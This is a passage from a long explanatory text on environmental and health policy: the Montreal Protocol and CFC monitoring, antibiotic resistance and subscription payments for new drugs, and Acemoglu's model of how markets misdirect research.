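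It is hard to show how much the trade restrictions mattered, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in a 1997 paper in the *Journal of Public Economics* that the treaty at first mostly formalized cuts that countries would have made anyway, since many had reduced emissions by more than it required before its emission limits applied. Their argument is reasonable for the early cuts in rich countries, although some of those cuts must have come from firms preparing for the new rules. It is much less convincing for China and India, which held out for money and received it.

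### What the United States stood to gain

The United States did not fit the payoff table. During the Reagan administration's internal debate in 1987, some officials opposed a strong treaty, and the press reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred relying on hats and sunglasses for protection. The Council of Economic Advisers concluded that preventing skin cancer deaths alone was worth far more than the controls would cost. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a fuller estimate as it wrote the rules to carry out the treaty. Barrett reprints the totals, in billions of 1985 dollars.

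| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same US cuts with no treaty | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from avoiding more than 5 million deaths by 2165, so the totals depend heavily on how one values a life and discounts the distant future. The conclusion does not, because the benefits of acting alone would have covered the cost even if the EPA had overstated them by a factor of sixty.

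So the United States had good reason to act alone, which is unusual for a global problem and probably did a lot to get the treaty started. It still wanted other countries to join, because about 62% of the possible benefit depended on them. In 2020 the EPA estimated that the treaty, by then much stricter, would prevent 443 million skin cancers and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That is fewer deaths than originally estimated, but the treaty's benefits still appear to far exceed its costs.

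### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop if credible evidence showed they threatened health, and for the next decade it argued that such evidence didn't exist. In September 1986 an American industry group said it would accept limits on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont then supported an international agreement. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, by more than natural causes could explain. Nine days later DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

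That sequence suggests that evidence decided the matter, at least in 1988. Expected regulation better explains the 1986 change, because nobody had confirmed the cause of the Antarctic hole by then. An environmental group had sued the EPA, which had agreed to decide whether to regulate CFCs under existing American law. American firms that expected limits at home had a strong reason to want the same limits on their European and Japanese competitors.

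DuPont may have supported limits on CFCs because it expected to make money from the replacements. The original patents on CFCs had long expired, and the gases had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. The replacements were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost no damage because they contain no chlorine. Both cost several times as much as CFCs, and few firms knew how to make them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont used regulation to move the whole market to products on which it had an advantage.

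Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) rejects the popular account that DuPont had a substitute ready and wanted a ban so it could sell it. DuPont had largely stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely, and in 1986 it said it would still need about five years. It also stood to lose a lot of business to products that weren't fluorocarbons. The Canadian manufacturer Northern Telecom, for instance, stopped cleaning circuit boards with CFCs and reported that the change cost $1 million and saved $4 million, a saving nobody had looked hard for while CFCs were cheap and legal.

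The substitutes could make money only if governments restricted CFCs, because no refrigerator maker would have paid several times as much for a gas that cooled no better. The hope of profit would explain why DuPont stopped fighting the treaty, but it doesn't mean the company would have abandoned CFCs without one. Restricting lead would have taken away Ethyl's main product, whereas CFCs were only about 2% of DuPont's sales and the company could hope to sell the substitutes.

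### The world without the treaty

Several groups have simulated the atmosphere without controls on CFCs. In the best-known study, *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues used a model that calculates chemistry, winds and temperature together, so ozone loss can cool the stratosphere and the cooling can speed up further loss. They let ozone-destroying gases grow by 3% a year from 1974. In the simulation, global ozone fell 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. In the 2050s, the air above the tropics became cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole, and ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere fell almost to zero. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

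*Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* took a more cautious approach. Its simulation ended in 2013 and used winds and temperatures recorded by weather services instead of simulating the weather. Without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and the unusually cold spring of 2011 would have opened a deep hole over the Arctic, much closer to where people live.

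These shorter-term results are more reliable because small differences in the assumed growth rate compound over time. The gases increase about fifteenfold between 1974 and 2065 at 3% annual growth, but only fourfold at 1.5%.

The years before the treaty give some idea of what would have happened by default. Production of the two main CFCs fell after 1974, when many Americans stopped buying CFC spray cans and some companies dropped the gases voluntarily. The United States then banned most such sprays in 1978. Consumers could switch easily because pump sprays and other propellants were cheap. Nothing similar happened with refrigerators, foam or electronics, and by the mid-1980s production was growing again. Buyers' concern could end the uses that were easiest to replace, but it would probably not have ended the rest.

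### How monitoring caught illegal CFC-11

The treaty now covers about a hundred substances, and countries have phased out 99.5% of them, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Countries report their own production, but anyone with good enough instruments can check the global total, because the gases spread through the atmosphere worldwide.

CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, shows how the check works. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys very roughly 100,000 tonnes of it a year. If the amount in the atmosphere falls by only 50,000 tonnes, another 50,000 must have come from somewhere:

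emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total

Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so some emissions were expected. But they should have declined as the foam aged, and countries had reported almost no new production since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source was in the north, and samples from Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

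Later that year the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan and wind models to trace 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions were back to about their level before the rise. No company controlled the evidence on CFC-11 the way Ethyl and GM had controlled the research on lead.

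The rest of the rise remains unexplained, partly because large areas of the world have no station close enough to trace a leak. Some emissions of HFC-23 are also unexplained. Factories produce this very powerful greenhouse gas as a by-product when they make one of the HCFCs. The treaty's expert panels told the 2025 meeting of members that actual emissions are 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year higher than they can account for, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The excess warms the climate about as much as 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gap has been wide since 2015, when a UN market that had paid factories to destroy the gas ended, though the panel called any link speculative.

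At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, members discussed building more stations, especially in the global South, but they could not agree on how host countries would run them and made no decision, according to Ozone Secretariat staff. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned in September that the number of ground stations tracking ozone itself is also falling (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Satellites still cover the globe, but air samples revealed the most serious known violation of the treaty, and poorer measurements could make future violations harder to detect.

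### The ozone layer in 2026

Recovery is slow because the gases last so long. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026.

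Single years are a poor guide to this trend. According to the September bulletin from WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and at its worst the Antarctic was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres during the peak season, a third more than the year before.

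The level of the chemicals can't have changed that much in a year. NOAA (2026) attributes the size of the ozone hole to an unusually strong polar vortex, which kept a larger area of air cold enough for the reactions that destroy ozone. Weather systems that usually disturb the vortex were especially weak in August and September. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 10% to 20%) larger if the chemicals had been at their 2000 level.

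Suzanne Paulson, an atmospheric chemist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Kovac (2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*) that recovery has been slower than scientists predicted and that recent years have brought no major improvement. She said this before the large hole of 2026 had fully developed. Because weather can make the hole larger or smaller in any given year, the decline in chlorine is better evidence of recovery than the size of any one hole.

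The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators expected only about 0.5% to escape and thought this use would decline. Instead, the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to a *Nature Communications* study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The study estimates that at current rates, this leakage could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

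### Replacing the replacements

HFCs solved the ozone problem but, like CFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases. Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that by 2010 the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, would have cut greenhouse emissions by five to six times as much as the first target of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Growing use of HFCs threatened to cancel part of this cut. Consumption was rising by 10% to 15% a year in 2016, when members agreed in Kigali to bring HFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

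The Kigali Amendment requires rich countries to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries to cut them by 80% or 85% by the mid-2040s. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The report projects that the cuts will avoid 0.1 °C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5 °C by 2100. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment.

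An expert panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Members agreed on $695 million, down from nearly $1 billion in the previous budget, and $335 million of it is left over from earlier budgets. The reduction may matter less than it appears to, because developing countries had not used much of the previous budget. But most of their cuts are still to come, and the fund's payments persuaded some of them to join.

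### Why carbon dioxide has been harder

The same method has worked less well for carbon dioxide, mainly because giving up fossil fuels costs far more than giving up CFCs. A few dozen chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, for a limited number of uses, and could sell the substitutes themselves. Coal, oil and gas still supply most of the world's energy, and many of the companies and countries that produce them have no comparable replacement to sell. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the EPA's ozone figures with an estimate by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. On numbers like those, the United States had no reason to lead, and it never ratified Kyoto. Later research has raised estimates of climate damage. Trade limits are also harder to use for carbon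 dioxide. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but almost every product takes some fossil fuel to make, so a ban on trade with non-members would have to cover nearly everything they sell. Kyoto had no such limits, and it set no emission targets for developing countries, including China. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making a few products, such as steel and cement, a modest version of the same idea. Cheap solar panels and batteries are making the problem more like the CFC one, at least for electricity and cars, because they are substitutes that some countries want to buy anyway.

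## Antibiotics and benefits that wear out with use

Governments phased out CFCs and leaded petrol because they did harm, but people want to keep using antibiotics. Every use gives resistant bacteria an advantage, so the drugs become less effective the more people take them. Governments have had to get penicillin made in quantity, discourage unnecessary use of existing antibiotics, and find a way to pay for new ones that doctors will seldom prescribe.

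### From mould to medicine

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at a London hospital, noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. He named the active substance penicillin but could not purify it, and his 1929 paper barely mentioned treating patients. Fleming sent the mould to anyone who asked, but for a decade nobody made progress towards a medicine, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017).

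Companies had little reason to try developing penicillin. It was unstable, the mould made very little of it, and a natural product was hard to patent. Many scientists also doubted that any chemical could cure ordinary bacterial infections, until the sulfa drugs did so in the mid-1930s. An Oxford University team under Howard Florey then purified penicillin and showed in 1940 that it protected mice. In 1941 their first patient, a policeman with a severe infection, improved within days but died after the supply ran out.

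British chemical firms were busy with the war, so Florey took the problem to the United States. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised the yield tenfold by feeding the mould corn-steep liquor, a by-product of starch-making. It also found strains that grew throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface of a dish. The most productive strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*.

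Private firms paid for much of the development. Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, found that Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle declined government research contracts for natural penicillin and used their own money, perhaps because they disliked the patent terms. A federal medical research committee persuaded the firms to share some of their results and spent about 8% of its budget on buying penicillin for trials. From 1943 the War Production Board chose 21 manufacturers and gave them priority for building materials. The government built some of the plants and paid prices that covered the manufacturers' costs plus a profit. In Britain, a minister told Parliament that the state bought most of the output and that the Distillers Company ran a government factory (Hansard, 1946).

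American output of penicillin rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945. By 1949 the price of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 to less than ten cents.

The programme also backed chemical synthesis of penicillin, which took a great deal of effort from officials and companies but did not work in time for the war. Costello (1966), in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry*, argues that firms preferred synthesis because they could patent a synthetic product. That was probably part of the reason, but Merck had also seen synthetic vitamins replace natural extracts, and the government's own scientists thought synthesis was more likely to succeed.

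Penicillin would probably have reached patients without the wartime programme, though later. Three American companies had begun research on it before Florey arrived. A yeast company in the occupied Netherlands made it secretly, starting from Fleming's 1929 paper and growing the mould in milk bottles. The company had it on sale by January 1946.

Once penicillin was cheap, competition drove much of the search for its successors. Anyone could make the drug, so profits collapsed and firms looked for new antibiotics they could patent. Costello points out that streptomycin, chlortetracycline and chloramphenicol all came to market through companies that had fared badly with penicillin.

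### How use wears out a drug

A serious infection can involve billions of bacteria. They make occasional errors when they copy their DNA, and a few of these errors happen to protect a cell from a particular drug. Bacteria can also pick up resistance genes from their neighbours, often on small loops of DNA called plasmids that can move between species. An antibiotic then kills the ordinary bacteria, and the resistant ones multiply in the space that is left:

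new ratio of resistant to ordinary = old ratio × (share of resistant cells surviving ÷ share of ordinary cells surviving)

Suppose one cell in a million is resistant, and a course of treatment kills 99.9% of the ordinary cells but only 10% of the resistant ones. Each course multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary cells by 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. If both kinds regrow equally well between courses, 0.09% of the bacteria are resistant after the first course, 45% after the second and 99.9% after the third, so the drug seems to work well until shortly before it fails.

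Most of the bacteria that an antibiotic pill reaches live harmlessly in the gut or on the skin, but they can carry resistance genes for months and pass them to more dangerous species. Stopping the drug reduces resistance slowly, if at all. Resistant bacteria often grow a little more slowly than susceptible ones, but if the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria falls by 1% per generation, it takes about 70 generations to halve. Further mutations can also remove this disadvantage.

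The cost of resistance falls mainly on people other than the patient. Suppose a course of antibiotics costs $10 and adds $40 to the future cost of resistant infections. Someone with a mild sinus infection who values the treatment at $30 gains $20 by buying it, but society as a whole loses $20. For someone with pneumonia, the treatment may be worth many thousands of dollars, far more than the $40. Curing a contagious patient also protects others. A $40 tax on every course would therefore be a poor remedy, because it might stop a poor person with pneumonia from buying the drug but not a rich person with a cold.

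In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) described the same problem with a story. Mr X buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving bacteria become resistant and infect his wife, who dies because the drug no longer works. Fleming feared that once anyone could buy penicillin in a shop, "the ignorant man may easily underdose himself".

He was right that one person's careless use could kill another. But his advice to use enough was incomplete, because unnecessary and overlong courses also favour resistant bacteria. His example has not held up either, since penicillin can still treat the streptococcus that most often causes bacterial sore throats. Staphylococci fitted his warning much better. At one London hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found penicillin resistance in 14% of staphylococcal infections in 1946 and 59% in 1948.

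### Antibiotics in animal feed

Around 1950, researchers at Lederle reported that chicks grew faster when their feed contained residues from making chlortetracycline. Farmers soon began giving small doses of antibiotics to healthy chickens, pigs and calves. This increased growth by a few per cent, but it also exposed bacteria in whole herds to weeks of doses too low to kill them all.

Britain set up a committee under the biologist Michael Swann after resistant salmonella spread from calves to people. Its 1969 report recommended requiring farmers to have a prescription before adding drugs important for treating people or animals to feed. Britain applied this rule to penicillin and the tetracyclines in 1971. But vets could still prescribe both for entire herds, and farmers could still use growth promoters that were not themselves human medicines.

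One of these, avoparcin, turned out to be a serious gap because it is chemically so similar to vancomycin, a hospital drug of last resort, that bacteria resistant to one usually resist the other. In 1994 Danish doctors used 24 kg of vancomycin, while Danish farmers used 24,000 kg of avoparcin.

Denmark banned the growth promoter avoparcin in 1995, and its farmers had stopped using all growth promoters by the beginning of 2000. According to a 2002 review for the World Health Organization (WHO), total antibiotic use in Danish livestock fell from 206 tonnes in 1994 to 94 tonnes in 2001, even though vets treated more sick piglets. Raising a pig cost about 1% more, by the review's estimate.

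In Danish chickens, the share of one common gut bacterium that was resistant to vancomycin also fell, from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs, it hardly changed until farmers stopped using another drug, tylosin, as well as avoparcin. The genes for resistance to tylosin and vancomycin were on the same plasmid, so using tylosin had preserved resistance to both.

The European Union banned the antibiotic growth promoter avoparcin in 1997, four others in 1999 and the rest from January 2006. In the Netherlands, vets at first prescribed antibiotics to replace much of what the bans removed. Dutch sales of veterinary antibiotics then fell by more than half between 2009 and 2014, after the government had set targets for total use. Across 25 European countries, sales per kilogram of livestock fell by 53% between 2011 and 2022, according to the European Medicines Agency. Most of that fall came well after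 the bans, so targets and better records probably mattered at least as much as the bans did.

The benefit to human patients is harder to measure. Some of the best evidence comes from China, which stopped the use of colistin, another last-resort drug, as a growth promoter in 2017. Yang Wang and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2020 that production of colistin for feed fell from about 27,000 tonnes in 2015 to 2,500 in 2018. The share of healthy people carrying gut bacteria with a particular colistin-resistance gene fell from 14% in 2016 to 6% in 2019. These figures don't measure deaths, but they suggest that colistin use on farms had been spreading resistance to the public.

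### Deaths and resistance rates

Resistance directly caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021, according to estimates from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* that *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* summarises. These people would have lived if the same infection had responded to treatment. In total, an estimated 4.71 million people died with a resistant infection, including those whom a working drug might not have saved. The forecast for 2050, if nothing changes, is 1.91 million deaths directly caused by resistance. *Multidrug-Resistant Infections and Metabolic Syndrome* repeats an older projection of 10 million.

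The same estimates put direct deaths at 1.06 million in 1990, so the total grew by less than a tenth while the world's population grew by almost half. Vaccines, cleaner water and better care prevented many infections, so the slow growth doesn't mean resistance was under control. Deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half. Among people over 70 they rose by more than 80%, partly because there are many more people of that age. Many countries have few laboratories, so much of the data comes from statistical models.

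WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* estimated that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance increased in more than 40% of the drug-bacterium combinations that WHO tracked. More than 55% of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections, resisted the cephalosporins that doctors usually try first. These rates may overstate resistance in poorer countries, where laboratories often test only the patients whose first treatment has failed.

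### Has stewardship failed?

Antibiotic stewardship is the effort to give antibiotics only to patients who need them, in the right dose and for no longer than necessary. It has largely failed, judged by world totals. Human consumption rose by 65% between 2000 and 2015. Eili Klein and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in *PNAS*, found a further 16% rise between 2016 and 2023 in the 67 countries with data.

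Some countries have cut their antibiotic use. Swedish doctors and officials started a national programme in 1995, and by 2016 antibiotic prescriptions per person outside hospitals were 43% below their 1992 level. Among children under five, they fell by 73%. Sweden still has some of the lowest resistance rates in Europe, though it began with low rates and certain resistant gut bacteria have become more common there too.

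Finland offers a clearer test because its doctors quickly cut their use of macrolides, a group of antibiotics that includes erythromycin, by about 40% in the early 1990s. Helena Seppälä and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997 that resistance in the streptococci that cause sore throats fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996. Resistant strains also come and go for other reasons, so a decline in one country doesn't prove that cutting use lowers resistance.

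A much larger cut in Britain had no such effect. British doctors reduced their use of sulphonamides by about 97% in the 1990s. Virve Enne and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2001 that 40% of *E. coli* samples at a London hospital were resistant to sulphonamides in 1991 and 46% in 1999. Resistance probably persisted because, as in Danish pigs, the resistance genes were linked to others that helped the bacteria survive drugs still in use.

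Lower antibiotic use reliably slows the spread of resistance in theory and has sometimes reversed it in practice, but a drug that has lost its effectiveness cannot be counted on to regain it. Stewardship is therefore more valuable early in a drug's life, when there is more effectiveness to protect. There is also reason to call the global effort weak rather than futile, because most of the growth in consumption has been in countries that never ran programmes like Sweden's. Some of that growth is good, because it includes treatment for people who previously had none.

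### Why a reserve drug earns so little

Even good stewardship only slows resistance, so doctors eventually need new antibiotics. The best way to use a new one is to keep it for patients whom older drugs can't help. This keeps the drug effective for longer, but it also limits sales, which can ruin the company selling it.

Suppose a firm spends $500 million developing an antibiotic and has ten years to sell it before cheap copies arrive. Keeping it on the market costs $40 million a year for factories, safety studies and staff. The table shows the firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, before subtracting development costs, if hospitals pay $5,000 per course or if governments together pay a fixed $100 million a year. It ignores the small cost of making each extra course.

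| Patients treated each year | Paid per course | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 who have no alternative | 15 − 40 = −25 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| 20,000, most of whom could take an older drug | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 40 = 60 |

To recover its research costs, the firm needs $50 million a year, not counting interest. If hospitals pay per course, it must sell the drug to at least 18,000 patients, most of whom don't need it. With the fixed payment, the firm makes the same profit whether doctors use the drug freely or hardly at all, so it has no reason to promote the drug. In consumer electronics, a better product earns more because more people buy it, but an antibiotic may be most valuable when it is held in reserve in case everything else fails.

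Achaogen, a Californian company, won US approval in June 2018 for plazomicin, an antibiotic for complicated urinary infections. The US government had put more than $100 million into the company's research, but nobody had arranged to pay for having the drug available. Plazomicin brought in less than $1 million in 2018, and Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. A few months later, WHO added the drug to its list of essential medicines.

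Low sales don't always mean the market is undervaluing a drug. Merck has decided to stop US sales of Recarbrio, an antibiotic approved in 2019 for resistant infections. In *Merck pulls antibiotic for multidrug-resistant infections from US market*, published by the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre CIDRAP, Henry Skinner attributes such problems to the practice of holding new drugs in reserve. Skinner runs the AMR Action Fund, which invests in antibiotic companies. The physician Brad Spellberg disagrees, saying Recarbrio offered nothing meaningfully different from several rivals and "was never going to be used". Another physician, Amesh Adalja, thinks some patients with resistant *Pseudomonas* infections will miss it. If Spellberg is even partly right, paying the same fixed sum for every new antibiotic would reward companies for developing near-copies.

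### Subscriptions in Britain and America

Britain has tried to solve this by basing the fee on each drug's value to the health service. In 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) began paying a fixed annual fee for two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. The fee was £10 million for each, according to National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement*. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model guidance on commercial arrangements* explains that the amount depends mainly on an assessment of this value, not on how much of the drug doctors use.

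The expanded scheme has £100 million a year and will pay £5 million to £20 million per drug, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. That is enough for 5 to 20 drugs. Contracts can run for up to 16 years, according to the AMR Industry Alliance, a trade group. They were due to start on 1 April 2026, but at least part of the process seems to have run late. NHS England was still publishing notices about the evaluation work in the summer of 2026, and a contract summary on the procurement website Stotles lists final evaluations among the remaining tasks.

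Britain can't support a new antibiotic by itself, because its maximum subscription fee is less than a third of the $90 million a year that the firm in the example needs. The drug becomes less effective with use, but its invention is a public good, so each country has a reason to let the others pay for it.

That is why the United States, with its large drug market, matters so much. The PASTEUR Act would have the federal government sign similar contracts. Its sponsors first introduced it in 2020, and it had never reached a floor vote by the time they reintroduced it in 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. The House version went to committee on 4 February, and LegiScan's *PASTEUR Act of 2026* (2026) shows no progress beyond that. Five senators introduced their own version in June.

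The bill would provide $6 billion, according to Senator Bennet's office (2026). Annual payments would range from $75 million to $300 million per drug, as the AMR Action Fund's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress* notes. If each contract lasted ten years, the money would cover eight drugs at the lowest rate or two at the highest. Even the lowest payment would be far more than Achaogen earned.

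A European Union pharmaceutical reform adopted on 25 November 2026 includes a voluntary subscription model. The German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* contains a call for Germany to put it into practice, which suggests that much still depends on individual governments.

*Reinventing the antimicrobial pipeline* proposes public ownership instead. It argues that taxpayers already finance much of the research, so they might as well own the drugs and manage their use. This would remove the pressure to sell, and the wartime programme is a respectable precedent. But officials would have to choose which compounds to develop, and they could choose badly, as they did in the 1940s when they favoured synthetic penicillin. Under a subscription, companies bear the cost of failures and the public pays only for drugs that work.

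### Why there is no Montreal Protocol for antibiotics

Antibiotics have no full substitute, whereas the makers of CFCs could sell other products. Vaccines and clean water prevent some infections, but surgery and cancer treatment would still depend on antibiotics. A treaty would have to separate good uses from bad ones, and millions of doctors, farmers, pharmacists and patients decide how the drugs are used. Air samples exposed illegal CFC production, but no comparable test would detect a village shop selling antibiotics for colds. Trade penalties would also be hard to defend if they kept medicines from sick people.

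Countries have more reason to act alone than they had with CFCs, because much of a country's resistance comes from its own antibiotic use. Resistance in Denmark's chickens fell within five years, whatever farmers did elsewhere. But resistant bacteria also spread between countries. In 2008 doctors in Sweden found a new gene, NDM-1, in a patient who had been treated in India. The gene protects bacteria from nearly all of the strongest hospital antibiotics, and it has since been found on every inhabited continent.

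Governments have so far agreed on goals for antibiotic resistance but not on limits to antibiotic use. In a 2024 United Nations declaration, they set a target of cutting deaths associated with resistance 10% by 2030. They also promised to reduce antibiotic use on farms "meaningfully" but set no figure, and the declaration has no penalties.

Equal cuts for every country would also be unjust, because many people still can't get the antibiotics they need. Anant Mishra and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2025 that, in eight low- and middle-income countries including India, only about 7% of patients with certain highly resistant infections received a suitable drug in 2019. The global burden study estimated that better infection care and access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries extra years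 to stop using CFCs, but an antibiotic treaty would have to help many of them use more antibiotics.

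## When steering chose well and when it went wrong

Governments pay subscriptions for antibiotics to encourage companies to invent drugs that would not be profitable from ordinary sales. Few economists object to public funding for research in general, since inventors keep little of the value they create. Influencing what researchers work on is more controversial, because it helps only if the market directs research badly and the government can do better.

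### Why markets may invent the wrong things

In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) modelled an economy in which a fixed number of scientists can work on either of two competing technologies, such as clean and dirty energy. Each scientist chooses whichever will earn more, regardless of harm to outsiders. Earnings depend on how many people will buy the invention, how far its price exceeds the cost of making it, and how much earlier work there is to build on.

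Research he cites supports these assumptions. After American policy changes in the 1980s and 1990s enlarged the market for several vaccines, clinical trials of those vaccines became about two and a half times as likely. Profit also affects cancer research. Patents last a fixed number of years, so a drug that companies can test quickly has longer to earn money before copies arrive. This favours treatments for late-stage cancer over prevention, which takes many years to test.

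A large market isn't a distortion in itself, because more people benefit from the invention. In the model, the market goes wrong only when profit margins or harms to outsiders differ between the two technologies:

ideal mix ÷ market mix = [(margin₁ ÷ margin₂) × (1 − harm₂) ÷ (1 − harm₁)]^amplifier

The "mix" is the level of technology 2 relative to technology 1, so a result below 1 means that the market produces too much of technology 2. In Acemoglu's symbols:

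n(SP) ÷ n(EQ) = [(μ₁/μ₂)⋅(1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁)⋅(1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Here μ is the markup over cost, so the margin, or profit as a share of the price, is μ/(1 + μ). τ is the harm to outsiders as a share of what the technology contributes to output. σ measures how easily the economy can substitute between the two technologies, and δ measures how much past work on one helps with further work on it. The formula applies when δσ is below 1. Above 1, past work matters so much that all the scientists end up on one technology.

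For energy, Acemoglu assumes equal margins, so they cancel out. He puts fossil fuels' climate damage within the United States at 13%, which leaves 0.87 in the brackets. His estimates of σ (2.73) and δ (0.19) give an amplifier of about 5.7, and 0.87 to that power is about 0.45. The ideal ratio of fossil to clean technology would therefore be less than half the ratio the market produces. If past work gave no advantage, the amplifier would be 2.73 and the result 0.68.

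These are his main estimates.

| Technology the market overproduces | Alternative | Source of the distortion | Ideal mix ÷ market mix | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Tools that help workers | Displaced workers lose 15% of their pay | 0.82 | About 1% |
| Treatments for existing disease | Prevention | Margins of 63%, against 32% for prevention | 0.43 | 5–6% of health consumption |
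| Fossil energy | Clean energy | Climate damage within the US | 0.44 | 2–3% |

The figures are sensitive to errors because the amplifier magnifies them. In alternative calculations for automation, the figure ranges from 0.34 to 0.91. Counting climate damage to the whole world reduces the energy figure almost to zero, which would mean stopping nearly all work on fossil technology. For health, a second method compares years of healthy life gained per dollar. It puts the mix closer to the ideal, at about 0.6, but roughly triples the estimated loss of welfare.

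The data also match the model's categories only loosely. Acemoglu had no detailed figures on research into prevention and cure, so he estimated σ and δ from medical articles on 279 diseases. His energy estimates come from car patents. The model treats every advance in a dirty technology as harmful, although a more efficient engine can burn less fuel. He describes the results as suggestive, and they are stronger evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

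### Can officials know better?

*AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues against steering on the grounds that nobody can foresee where an invention will lead. In 1964, a few years after building the first laser, Theodore Maiman called it "a solution seeking a problem". Lasers later became essential to surgery and telecommunications. Automatic telephone switches put many women out of work, and those who found new jobs often earned less. But later generations of young women found other work, and the switches led to modern digital networks. An official who blocked the switches to protect jobs would also have blocked those networks.

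The essay also warns that the largest firms may end up writing the rules, because they know more than the regulators. Governments have also backed bad ideas. Britain and France paid to develop the supersonic airliner Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service.

Acemoglu agrees that companies are better than officials at finding promising inventions, and he wants governments to correct only distortions they can measure, such as pollution. This is a good answer for a tax like Pigou's, but in Acemoglu's model the government moves scientists directly from one technology to the other, because he assumes it can't fully tax the harm. Somebody would then have to decide which projects count as clean or preventive, which is easy for a solar panel but would have been impossible for the laser in 1964.

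### How solar panels became cheap

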